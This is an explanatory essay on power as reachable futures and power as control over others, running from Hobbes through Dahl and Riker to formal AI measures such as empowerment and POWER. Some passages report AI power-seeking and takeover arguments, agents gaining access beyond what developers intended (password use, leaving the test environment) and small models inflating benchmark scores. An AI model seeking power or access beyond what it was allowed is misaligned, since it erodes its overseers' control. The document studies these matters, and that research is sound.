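# Power as Reachable Futures and Power as Control over Others

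## Two meanings of power, and the question of a shared world

Power is a basic concept in political philosophy and the social sciences, and economists, game theorists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have formalized it. The word has two common meanings, and people often switch between them. A person may be powerful because she can do and get many things, or because other people do what she tells them.

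Imagine a hermit who owns good land, a full set of tools and the skill to use them. She can grow several crops, build, hunt, weave, or spend the winter reading, but she lives too far from anyone to help, hinder, pay or threaten them. Now imagine a ruler who cannot leave his bed, dress himself or lift a spade, but whose subjects carry out every order he gives. If he wants a road, they build one.

The hermit can bring about many different futures on her own, but she has no control over other people. The ruler controls everyone and can do almost nothing himself. He depends on his subjects' obedience even for his meals, whereas the hermit can feed herself.

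The hermit has *power-to*, which is an agent's ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not other agents are involved. She lacks the ruler's *power-over*, which is an agent's ability to change what another agent does, can do, or gets. An order to march changes what a soldier does, a locked gate changes what a traveller can do, and a tax changes what a farmer gets.

The ruler also has a great deal of power-to, since the road is an outcome he can bring about, but nearly all of it comes from his power-over. The hermit is the clearer test case because she has power-to and no power-over.

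Both terms refer to abilities, which a person may have and never use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) quotes the political theorist Steven Lukes, whose later work describes power as a potentiality that may never become actual. A farmer who could dam a stream but never does still has power-over the people downstream. Likewise, the hermit who leaves others alone lacks power-over only if nothing she could do would affect them.

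### Hobbes's two definitions

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave a classic statement of each idea. In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2023) traces the power-to tradition to Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) and finds the rival tradition, in which power is a relation of superiority between people, in his *Elements of Law* (1640).

The later definition is simpler. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that a man's power is his "present means; to obtain some future apparent good". The good is "apparent" because it only has to seem good to the person who wants it. Some of these means are natural, such as unusual strength, prudence or eloquence. Others are instrumental, such as riches, reputation and friends, which people acquire through their natural powers or through luck and then use to acquire more.

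The hermit's skills and tools fit this definition, but most of Hobbes's examples are closer to the ruler's power. He writes that the greatest human power combines the powers of many people, by their consent, in one person who can direct them all. Servants and friends are also power because they are "strengths united". In *Leviathan*, then, command over others is one means of obtaining future goods.

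In the *Elements of Law*, Hobbes starts from much the same list: the faculties of body and mind, and then the riches, authority, friendship and good fortune that people acquire with them. He then argues that one man's power resists and hinders the effects of another's. Power is therefore no more than "the excess of the power of one above that of another", and equal opposing powers cancel out. Field (2014), in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, calls this the positionality claim and explains it with two people racing for an apple. The faster runner gets the apple, and the slower runner gets nothing for her speed, even if she is very fast by ordinary standards.

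To compare the definitions, suppose a single number could express a person's means, and that Ann has 6 and Ben has 4. A good harvest then gives each of them 5 more, so Ann has 11 and Ben has 9. By the definition in *Leviathan*, both have become more powerful, because both have more means to obtain what they want. By the definition in the *Elements*, Ann's power is her excess over Ben, which is still 2, so neither has gained power.

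More generally, suppose Ann has means *a* and Ben has means *b*. Ann's excess over Ben is *a* − *b*, and Ben's excess over Ann is *b* − *a*. These always add up to zero, so any change that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, however rich both people become. But *a* and *b* can both rise, so everyone can gain power if it is measured by means, but not if it is measured by excess over others.

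Read (1991), in *Thomas Hobbes*, compares the two statements and argues that, when power is defined as present means to a future good, one person's gain need not come at another's expense. Whether people do in fact gain together depends on which goods they want. Hobbes's "glory" is the pleasure of thinking oneself more powerful than a rival, and two rivals cannot both be right about that. But people can gain wealth in ways that take nothing from anyone, and peace makes both neighbours safer at once.

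It also depends on how people get others to cooperate. In Read's example, two people both want leisure, and their wishes are compatible until one secures his by enslaving the other. Read also notes that a person can in principle obtain goods through isolated activities that affect no one else, as the hermit does.

Hobbes may not have meant the comparative definition very seriously. Field points out that elsewhere in the *Elements* he mostly uses "power" for plain capacity. For instance, he describes evenly matched people as having equal power, though by the comparative definition they should have none. On her reading, how a person's power compares with that of others determines what it achieves but isn't part of what power is.

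Scholars also disagree about the *Leviathan* chapter. *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* (Read 2012) calls its definition of power purely power-to, because the definition does not mention effects on other people. Field argues that all power in *Leviathan* is social. The slow runner may still get the apple if her friends obstruct her rival, or if she is rich enough to buy it. Hobbes calls the sciences a small power because few people recognise them. Field adds that command of nature is of little use to a scientist whose neighbours thwart her work.

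These readings are easier to reconcile than they look, because the definition doesn't mention other people, while nearly all the examples are about them. But Field's point is still relevant to the hermit. Her skills count in full partly because nobody is nearby to interfere with them. If she had neighbours, what she could do would depend on their actions.

### Options, policies and games

Describing exactly what a person can do, with or without neighbours, requires a few terms from decision theory and game theory. An *agent*, roughly, has goals in the world outside it and beliefs about that world, and behaves in whatever ways it believes will best achieve those goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives this account of artificial agents, but people are agents too, and firms, states and some AI systems can also count as agents. A *goal* is an outcome the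 agent is trying to bring about. Formal work usually represents an agent's goals by giving every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

An agent's *option set* is the courses of action open to it, each with the future it leads to. A *reachable future* is a state of the world that some course of action open to the agent would bring about. Say that the hermit has one plot and enough seed for one crop. In spring she can plant wheat, plant beans, or eat the seed. If she plants, then in autumn she can store the crop or feed it to her goats. That makes five courses of action:

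- plant wheat and store it
- plant wheat and feed it to the goats
- plant beans and store them
- plant beans and feed them to the goats
- eat the seed

If the goats grow equally fat on either crop, and nothing else about the outcome matters, there are only four reachable futures: a store of wheat, a store of beans, fat goats, or an empty store and thin goats. So more courses of action do not always mean more reachable futures. A second, identical spade gives the hermit another way to dig the same plot but does not add a reachable future.

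Chance events such as the weather often make an action's outcome uncertain, in which case a course of action determines only how likely each future is. Tarsney therefore treats power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes, and counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of them. This is a power-to idea, and it applies to the hermit as well as the ruler.

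A *policy* specifies an action for each situation that may come up. "Plant wheat if the spring is wet and beans if it is dry" is a policy. With two kinds of spring and two crops, the hermit has four policies, including two that plant the same crop in either spring. Game theorists usually call a policy a "strategy".

The hermit faces only nature, which has no aims. Once she has neighbours, she is in a *game*, a situation in which each party's outcome depends on the others' actions as well as its own. A game is *constant-sum* if the parties' gains and losses always add up to the same total. Two farmers dividing ten buckets of water are in a constant-sum game, since every bucket one takes leaves one fewer for the other. "Zero-sum" is the case where the total is zero, but writers on power often use the term for all constant-sum games. Read contrasts "zero-sum" with "variable-sum", where both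 parties can gain or both can lose.

A *Nash equilibrium*, after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. It need not be a good result for anyone. Take two neighbours, A and B, each of whom either keeps the peace or attacks, with invented numbers for how well each of them does:

| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
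| **A keeps the peace** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A attacks** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

The totals are 8, 3, 3 and 2, so the game is not constant-sum. Mutual peace is a Nash equilibrium, because a neighbour who switches to attacking drops from 4 to 3. Mutual war is another, because a neighbour who stops attacking alone drops from 1 to 0.

Trust determines which of the two they end up in. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will attack. A's average payoff is 4 − 4*p* if she keeps the peace and 3 − 2*p* if she attacks. Attacking is the better choice when *p* is more than one half, so A may strike first even if she prefers peace to every other outcome in the table.

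This is close to Hobbes's state of nature, his name for life without a government. People there cannot trust one another, so in Read's account each has to act as if one person's gain were always another's loss, although almost everyone loses as a result. People can therefore behave as we would expect under the comparative definition, even in a world where they could all have gained. The fact that rivals fight over power is by itself weak evidence that the amount of power is fixed.

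### Two questions

The hermit is clearly powerful by the definition in *Leviathan*, since she has ample present means to future goods. The definition in the *Elements* is hard to apply to her because she has no rival for her power to exceed. Modern writers disagree as well. Pansardi (2011), for example, argues in *'Power to' and 'Power over'* that power-to itself refers to social relations, of which the hermit has none.

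The other question is whether, when agents share a world, an increase in one agent's option set must shrink the option sets of others. If power meant only the excess of one person's means over another's, a gain for one would be a loss for the other by definition. The question is open when power means power-to. The answer may then depend on what the agents share, what each of them wants, and what they do with the options they gain, though some theorists hold that the total amount of power is fixed regardless.

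AI researchers ask this second question because of the argument that power helps with a wide variety of goals, so artificial agents will seek it and, in doing so, disempower humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out this argument in order to dispute it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) notes that if human options grew along with the machine's, it would be debatable whether the machine's power-seeking was a problem at all. But space and resources are finite, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) argues that even an AI assistant that only tries to help its user can leave the people around that user unable to reach futures they otherwise could have.

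## How an agent's reachable futures are measured

Three common measures show whether an agent's option set has grown or shrunk: a count of the states the agent can reach, an information measure called empowerment, and an average over possible goals called POWER. All three measure power-to and work for an agent on its own, such as the hermit.

### Counting reachable states

A simple measure is the number of different states an agent can reach in *n* steps. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) begin with an even simpler one, the number of moves an agent can make. Players of the board game Othello improved their strategy when they discovered the value of this number, which is called "mobility". But many moves can lead to the same result, so it makes more sense to count different results.

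An agent can have far more sequences of actions than places it can reach. Suppose an agent on a grid can step north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. Five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of moves, but on an open grid these end on only 61 squares. *Empowerment*, an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), describes a 10 × 10 maze in which walls reduce this to between 11 and 46 squares, depending on where the agent starts.

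The count depends on *n*, the number of steps. With one step, an agent in a cramped room can reach five squares, the same as an agent in an open field. With enough steps, an agent can reach every square in the maze from any starting point, so all starting points get the same score. Positions get different scores only when *n* is between these extremes.

Simply counting reachable futures also ignores how likely the agent is to reach each one. A woman who buys a lottery ticket can reach a future in which she is rich, and that future counts as much as one she can reach by crossing the room.

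Counting reachable futures also gives trivial differences the same weight as important ones. If the hermit can leave her spade at any of a hundred spots along a fence, she has a hundred reachable futures, nearly all alike. Most people would say that someone who can farm, fish or move to a town has more choice than the hermit, even with only three reachable futures.

### Empowerment

Empowerment corrects for chance. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv took the idea from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. The hermit can be thought of as using her actions to send herself a message. She chooses her actions in spring, and in autumn she looks around and tries to work out which ones she chose. Her empowerment is the most information she could send this way.

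The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Let *A* be the agent's actions and *S* the state it later observes. The uncertainty about *S* for someone who doesn't know the actions is *H*(*S*), and the uncertainty that remains once they know the actions is *H*(*S* | *A*). The difference is the *mutual information* between actions and later states:

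*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

The mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. An agent that always takes the same action sends no information. Empowerment is therefore defined as the greatest mutual information that any mix of actions would give.

In a deterministic world, the agent's actions fully determine the resulting state, so *H*(*S* | *A*) is zero. *H*(*S*) is largest when every reachable state is equally likely, so the agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states. Eight states give 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions can identify one of eight. The maze positions with 11 and 46 reachable squares have 3.46 and 5.52 bits of empowerment.

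When chance affects outcomes, empowerment no longer depends only on the number of reachable futures. Suppose the hermit has a sluice that can send water to her east or west field. If it always works, she has 1 bit of empowerment. If it sends water to the wrong field one time in ten, she has 0.53 bits. If it does so half the time, she has none, although both futures are still reachable.

In the original definition, *S* is what the agent perceives. Klyubin and his co-authors point out that a neurosurgeon may see that you can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive the effect. The definition can miss power-over for the same reason. A farmer whose dam dries up fields he never sees has power over the people downstream, but his empowerment score would not include it. Some later work avoids the problem by using the actual state of the world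 instead of the agent's observations.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's *potential* empowerment, the maximum it could achieve, from its *effective* empowerment, the amount it achieves by behaving in a particular way. Potential empowerment is the closer match to power-to. A hiker on a mountain peak with trails in every direction has high potential empowerment, but if she always takes the same trail down, her effective empowerment is zero.

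### POWER

POWER measures how well an agent could do from a given state, on average, across many possible goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues introduced it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) to make precise the claim that intelligent agents tend to seek power. Harris, of Gladstone AI, explains the idea by asking how you would prepare today for a future goal you don't yet know. You would probably save money, make friends and learn useful things, because these help with many goals.

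Each possible goal is a *reward function*, *R*, which gives every state a number for how good it is to spend one step there. For a state *s*,

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over *R* of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The *discount rate*, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A reward *k* steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power *k*. With γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a thousandth of its full amount, and with γ = 0.99 it counts for about nine tenths.

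*V*(*s*) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect, starting from *s*, if it followed the best policy for *R*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can't control it.

The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result on the scale of a single step's reward. An agent that receives a reward *r* at every step from the next one onward has a discounted total of γ*r* + γ²*r* + γ³*r* + … = γ*r*/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by (1 − γ)/γ gives *r*. Without the factor, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

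In his experiments with mazes, Harris found that γ changes which positions have the most POWER. For a short-sighted agent (low γ), all the junctions score about the same, because each offers several immediate moves. For a far-sighted agent (high γ), POWER is concentrated near the centre of the maze, because no square is very far from there.

### What another option is worth

We can work out the formula by hand in one simple case. Suppose the hermit must choose one of *n* valleys and stay there for good. We don't know what she wants, so we draw each valley's reward independently at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. She always picks the valley with the highest reward, so her POWER is the average value of the highest of *n* random draws.

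The chance that a single draw is below some number *x* is *x*, so the chance that all *n* draws are below it is *x* to the power *n*. The highest draw therefore averages *n*/(*n* + 1), and going from *n* valleys to *n* + 1 raises that average by 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)).

| Valleys to choose from | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | POWER added by one more valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
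| 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 3.17 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 99 | 6.63 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

An agent with no choice still has a POWER of 0.5, because a random valley is worth that much on average. Returns then diminish quickly, with the first eight extra valleys adding 0.4 and the next ninety adding only 0.09. One more valley adds nearly 1,700 times as much POWER for an agent that has one as for an agent that has 99. Empowerment also has diminishing returns, but they fall more slowly, because each doubling of the number of valleys adds one bit.

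The diminishing returns depend on the goals we average over, and in particular on how picky those goals are. With independent random rewards, an agent that has nine valleys to choose from will usually find one nearly as good as the best of 99. But suppose the world has 100 valleys and only one, equally likely to be any of them, is worth anything to the agent. With *n* valleys to choose from, its POWER is then *n*/100, so the ninety-ninth valley adds as much POWER as the second.

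### Where the measures disagree

Empowerment measures an agent's control over the state after a fixed number of steps, regardless of how the agent gets there. Turner and his co-authors show that it can therefore miss differences in control. To adapt their example, suppose the hermit can fish or hunt in summer and can winter in a cabin or a cave. In one version, fishing commits her to the cabin and hunting to the cave. In the other, she can combine them as she likes. In both versions she has two possible summers and two possible winters, so her empowerment at each stage is 1 bit. Her POWER is higher in the second, because she can choose the best summer and the best winter separately. They add that a version of empowerment covering the whole path could fix this.

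The measures can also rank two positions in opposite orders. *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves that empowerment sets a minimum on how well an agent can do on average, provided the world has a finite number of states and the goals favour no state in advance. A more empowered agent may still do worse, as in the paper's counterexample, which compares two reliable options with three unreliable ones.

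Suppose the first agent chooses between two end states and always gets the one it chooses. The second chooses among three, getting the one it chooses 84 percent of the time and each of the others 8 percent of the time. The first agent has more empowerment, at 1 bit compared with 0.79. But with random rewards as before, the second has slightly more POWER, at 0.69 compared with 0.67, because the third option raises its POWER more than the errors lower it.

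Both measures can be high even when an agent's futures are nearly identical. The hermit's hundred spots for her spade give her 6.64 bits of empowerment, and a POWER of 0.99 if each spot has its own independent reward. Ji and colleagues prove that in worlds where states vary continuously, as positions in space do, an agent's empowerment can grow without limit while all its futures stay within an arbitrarily small distance of one another. If similar states have similar rewards, the agent gains almost nothing by choosing among those futures.

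One remedy is to treat outcomes as the same when they differ by less than a set amount, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) does in one version of empowerment. Another is to average only over goals that give similar states similar rewards. If all hundred spots always had the same reward, the hermit's POWER would be 0.5, as if she had no choice. Both remedies seem reasonable, but someone has to decide in advance which differences matter.

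One problem with POWER is that it assumes the agent always finds the best policy. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. Turner and his co-authors therefore also define POWER relative to the policies an agent knows. Under this definition, an agent can gain power purely by learning. In their example, an agent faces five end states, two of which each require one exact action out of an astronomical number. With rewards like those above, its POWER is 0.5 if it acts at random, 0.75 once it can find the three easy end states, and 0.83 once it learns to reach all five.

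A reader of Harris's work asked why we should average over goals. A machine that was very good at making paperclips and useless for anything else would have low POWER, but most people would call it powerful. Harris replied that such a machine would probably gather resources that serve many goals and then use them up on paperclips, so its POWER would rise and then fall. That is plausible for a machine that starts with few resources, but it doesn't answer the objection. POWER measures how useful a position is for goals in general, and an agent with one goal may not need a position that is useful for others.

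*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* also considers many goals, but it raises a person's probability of attaining each one to a power greater than 1, then adds the results. This favours having some goals the person can reliably attain over having more goals with uncertain odds. If the exponent is 2, one certain goal and one hopeless goal total 1 + 0 = 1, while two goals with even odds total only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A plain average would rate the two cases equally.

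### Measuring AI agents

Until recently, researchers calculated empowerment mainly in small grid worlds and simple control problems. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates it in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The method trains an agent in a range of distinguishable skills, then trains it to move to states from which it can carry out many of them. The agents had no goal except empowerment, but they learned to gather resources, make tools and build houses at night, when enemies appear.

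The researchers had to decide what the agents should control, and they chose the agents' inventory. They left out health and hunger because an agent can also show control over its health by damaging it. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates empowerment from recorded behaviour.

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) apply the idea to AI systems that browse websites and use software by writing text. They estimate effective empowerment, meaning how much an agent's current action reveals about the states it later reaches. This is hard to estimate from text because many different sentences can describe the same state, so their method converts each description into a list of numbers that is similar for similar meanings. In small puzzles where they could calculate effective empowerment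 directly, the estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

They then tested whether agents with more empowerment also do better at their tasks. On three of four websites in a browsing benchmark, the correlation was strong, between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices. The correlation for the pooled browsing results was only 0.39. The browsing test covered only four models, including GPT-4o and o3, which are now old, so this is modest evidence that empowerment increases with general ability.

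The most relevant result for power concerns passwords. The researchers removed the automatic login from one website, so that an agent had to find the username and password on another page. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing a valid password had an average estimated empowerment of 0.154 bits, compared with −0.112 for an invalid one. (True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative value is an estimation error.) The researchers had not given the estimator any information that passwords were important. Song and colleagues suggest that such estimates could help flag when an AI agent gains more access than its developers intended.

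The estimates can also be misleading. One model scored well on a copy of Reddit partly because it went to real websites outside the test in 40 percent of its attempts. In a customer-service test, small models made up invalid commands, and the resulting variety of error messages raised their scores. The researchers also note that more options are not always better, since one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones.

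### Other agents as part of the environment

None of the three measures represents other people separately from the environment. The 2005 definition of empowerment divides the world into the agent's sensors, its actuators (the parts it acts with) and "the rest of the system", which includes other people. POWER uses the probability that each action will lead from one state to another, and any effect other people have is included in those probabilities.

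Suppose a ruler can order any one of three roads built, and a hermit can dig any one of three ditches. If each always gets the chosen result, both have three reachable futures, 1.58 bits of empowerment and, with random rewards for the results, a POWER of 0.75. The scores don't show that the ruler depends on his subjects' obedience while the hermit depends on nobody. Song and his co-authors list this among the limits of their method, which does not capture an agent's indirect influence over what others believe and decide.

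The scores also don't measure effects on anyone else. If the hermit had neighbours and dammed a stream to water a second field, her score would rise by the same amount whether the dam left their land dry or protected it from floods. Turner and his co-authors wrote that they did not yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. Harris and other researchers have since studied this question by extending POWER to several agents.

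## How control over other agents is measured

We can measure how one agent changes what a second agent can do by applying the last section's measures to the second agent with and without the first agent's interference. The main formal definitions of power-over instead measure changes in what the second agent does or gets.

### Changing what someone does

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defines power this way: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He introduces the definition with two cases. If you stand on an American street corner and order every driver to keep to the right, you have no power over them even if they all do it, because they would have kept to the right anyway. But a police officer who sends the traffic down a side street does have power over the drivers.

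Dahl turns this into a difference between two probabilities. If *w* is something A might do and *x* is something B might do, the amount of A's power is

*M* = P(B does *x*, if A does *w*) − P(B does *x*, if A does not do *w*)

In Dahl's main example, a student called Jones has a 1 percent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from Dahl doesn't change that chance, so it gives him no power over Jones's reading. If Dahl threatens to fail Jones, the chance rises to 99 percent, and Dahl's power is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

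*M* can also be negative. If a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the request reliably makes the son go swimming instead, the father has negative power over him. Riker (1964) points out in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* that this is still a kind of control, because a father who knows how his son will react can ask for the opposite of what he wants.

Each value of *M* applies to one action and one response, so a person's overall power is hard to add up. Dahl could get ten students to attend a Friday exam, and the local police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying. Dahl thought no one could say who had more power without first deciding how to compare the two groups and the two responses.

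The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by comparing how often bills passed when each senator voted for them and when he voted against them. But a senator who correctly guessed how the majority would vote, and voted the same way, would rank at the top without influencing anyone. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. To solve it, researchers would need records of what each senator did before the vote, which they rarely have.

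### Changing what someone gets

The sociologist Georg Karlsson proposed a measure in 1962 that uses the other person's utility, meaning a number for how good an outcome is for them. As Riker presents it, the power of *i* over *j* is

*p*(*i*, *j*) = the most that *i* can make *j*'s utility be − the least that *i* can make it be

where *j* always responds as well as possible. Say that a farmer controls a sluice on a stream and sets it each winter, before his neighbour downstream decides what to plant. With the sluice open, her best harvest is worth 10 to her. With it closed, the best she can do is a dry crop worth 3. His power over her is 7. If she digs a well that guarantees her a harvest worth 8, his power falls to 2, although he can do exactly what he could do before.

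Utility has no natural unit, so a gap of 7 for one person and a gap of 7 for another may not be equally large. Karlsson's measure also ignores how much *i* would lose by doing the harm, as *Various Concepts of Power* (1976) points out. If closing the sluice would flood the farmer's own house, he would probably never do it, but his power over his neighbour would still be 7.

### Riker's two kinds of power

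Riker compared Dahl's and Karlsson's definitions with three others, including those of the psychologist Dorwin Cartwright and the political scientist James March. Cartwright's definition is similar to Dahl's, but instead of probabilities it uses the strength of the push A can give B, minus B's resistance. March compared people by how far each could narrow the range of possible outcomes.

The remaining definition is the Shapley–Shubik index, from *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). Voters could join a coalition in favour of a proposal in any order. In each order, one voter is *pivotal*, meaning that their vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A voter's power is the fraction of all possible orders in which they are pivotal.

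In one of Riker's examples, three voters have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs a majority. The voter with 50 votes is pivotal in four of the six possible voting orders, and each of the others is pivotal in one, so their scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The voter with 49 votes has no more power than the voter with one, because each can form a majority with the largest voter and the two cannot win without that voter.

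Riker calls power *ego-oriented* if it is the ability to raise one's own utility, and *other-oriented* if it is the ability to lower someone else's. He places the Shapley–Shubik index at the ego-oriented extreme, with March's definition close to it. He places Karlsson's definition at the other-oriented extreme, with Dahl's and Cartwright's nearby. He illustrates the difference with three people who have equal influence over an outcome and no influence over one another.

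| Definition | What it measures | Result for the three people |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley and Shubik | Chance of being the pivotal voter | 1/3 each |
| March | Ability to narrow the range of outcomes | All equal |
| Dahl | Change in the probability of another's action | 0 for every pair |
| Cartwright | Strongest push on another, less resistance | 0 for every pair |
| Karlsson | Gap between another's highest and lowest utility | 0 for every pair |

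Riker concludes that ego-oriented power never disappears from a group. Some outcome always occurs, so if one person loses influence over it, someone else must gain that influence. Other-oriented power can disappear, because it is possible that nobody can affect anybody else.

The first half of this conclusion depends on how the index works. Every order of voters has exactly one pivotal voter, so the scores always add up to 1, whatever the committee is deciding. The index measures each voter's share of control over a decision but not how much the decision matters.

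In a secret ballot, three voters can decide an outcome together without any of them changing how another votes, so none has power over another by Dahl's definition. But Karlsson's measure is zero only if the voters don't care about the result. Suppose they are voting on a bridge that is worth 10 to Ben. Ben votes for it and Cat votes against, so Ann's vote decides whether Ben gets 10 or nothing, and her power over him is 10. Riker avoids this by stipulating that the three have no influence on one another, which for Karlsson's measure has to include influence on one another's utility. Karlsson's measure will rarely be zero among people who share a world and care what happens in it.

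Riker also argues that the two kinds of power can move in opposite directions, because people may form a coalition against someone who can punish them. He traces the difference to two ideas of causation. One treats a cause as a recipe for producing an effect, which suits questions such as how a president can control Congress. The other treats a cause as the full set of necessary and sufficient conditions for an outcome. Riker wants complete explanations, so he recommends revising the usual definition of power in the ego-oriented direction, though he admits that his first impulse was to get rid of the concept.

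### Power as exposure to attack

AI researchers have a practical reason to measure power-over. If several AI agents work as a team, one faulty or hostile agent may be able to ruin the work of all the others. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to limit this risk. They define the *1-step adversarial power* of agent *j* over agent *i* as

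(*i*'s expected return if *j* behaves as usual) − (*i*'s expected return if *j* takes the worst possible action for *i* once, then behaves as usual)

An agent's return is the total reward it collects. Li and Dennis subtract this power, multiplied by a weight λ (lambda), from the agent's ordinary return, so a higher λ makes the agent more cautious. They illustrate the trade-off with what they call the Attack-Defense game, in which two agents each choose X, Y or Z. These are one agent's rewards:

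| | Other plays X | Other plays Y | Other plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays X** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent plays Y** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Agent plays Z** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent plays X, it normally gets 3, but the other agent could reduce that to 0 by attacking with Z, so the other agent has a power of 3 over it. Subtracting λ times this power makes X worth 3 − 3λ. If the agent plays Y, it gets 2 whatever the other agent does, so the other agent has no power over it and Y is worth 2. The two actions are worth the same when λ is 1/3. Above that, the agent prefers Y and gives up a third of its normal reward to be safe from the attack.

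Li and Dennis prove that penalising power with weight λ is equivalent to playing a modified game in which the other agent turns hostile for one step with probability λ. In the example, an agent that plays X in this modified game gets 3(1 − λ) on average, which is again 3 − 3λ.

The idea was tested in a cooking game based on Overcooked, in which two agents make soup, one with onions and the other with tomatoes. Each has a distant pot of its own, and they share a closer one. They can make nine soups if one of them uses the shared pot, but its partner can then spoil a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. If both use their own pots, they make only eight, but neither can spoil the other's. With λ at 0.25, the better of the two training methods reduced the agents' power over each other by about 60 percent and their reward by about 10 percent.

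In another version, the wrong mixture caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. Agents trained only for reward left each other exposed to average total losses of well over 100,000 over the game. Agents trained to limit power reduced that exposure to less than 150, again giving up about a tenth of their reward. These are small games in which both agents receive the same reward, so the results show that the method can work, but not how well it would work among agents with conflicting goals.

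The measure allows only one hostile action. If a neighbour would have to unlock your gate and then drive out your goats, his measured power over you is zero while the gate is locked, because he is assumed to behave normally again after unlocking it. Li and Dennis leave longer attacks to future work.

### Help and harm

Karlsson's measure covers help as well as harm, despite Riker's description of it as the ability to punish. Li and Dennis's covers only harm, and it depends on how the other agent usually behaves. For the farmer with the sluice, suppose that leaving it half open gives his neighbour a harvest worth 6:

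| The farmer's usual setting | Neighbour's harvest | His power over her (Karlsson) | His power over her (Li and Dennis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Half open | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Closed | 3 | 7 | 0 |

Under Li and Dennis's measure, a farmer who is already harming his neighbour as much as he can has no power over him. That is reasonable for engineers who want to know how much a working team could lose, but it would be strange to call a tyrant powerless for the same reason. Karlsson's measure gives 7 in every case, so it can't distinguish a generous farmer from a cruel one.

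Dahl's measure doesn't depend on B's welfare, so a teacher who makes Jones read a good book has as much power as one who makes him read a bad one. In the 1974 first edition of his book on power, the political theorist Steven Lukes required A's power over B to be against B's interests. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, notes that Lukes later called this a mistake and gave teaching, parenting and seat-belt rules as examples of power that can benefit the people subject to it.

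### Power that nobody uses

All these measures count unused power, because they depend on what an agent could do. Dahl has power over Jones even if he never makes the threat. *Power and Luck* (2012) quotes the philosopher Brian Barry, who likewise defines power as an ability to overcome resistance, whether or not anyone resists. He distinguishes it from luck, the chance of getting what you want without trying.

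Dahl's formula can confuse power with luck. Suppose Jones loves the book and has a 99 percent chance of reading it anyway. Dahl's threat adds nothing, so *M* is zero, which is correct because Dahl is just lucky. Now suppose Jones dislikes the book but reads it because he knows Dahl wants him to and fears what will happen if he doesn't. The chance is again 99 percent without any threat, so *M* is again zero, even though Jones reads the book only because of Dahl's power.

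Baldwin reports that Dahl revised his definition in 1976 partly to deal with such anticipated reactions. In the new version, A's preferences, rather than A's actions, change B's behaviour. We would then compare how likely Jones is to read the book if Dahl wants him to and if Dahl doesn't. Dahl has power over the fearful Jones, who would read it only in the first case, but not over the Jones who loves the book and would read it in both.

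### Power over beliefs and desires

*Power* (Lukes, 2005) distinguishes three dimensions of power. The first is winning open conflicts, which Dahl studied in the city politics of New Haven. The second, which the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described, is keeping an issue off the agenda. The third, Lukes's own, is shaping what people believe and want so that they consent and no conflict arises. Lukes argues that power is most effective when it is hardest to observe.

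Dahl's formula can in principle include influence over what people want. If A's propaganda makes B want to do *x*, B is more likely to do *x*, so *M* is positive. According to Baldwin, Lukes accepts that the 1957 definition covers all three dimensions of power, but thinks it is too broad to be the one that guided Dahl's research in New Haven.

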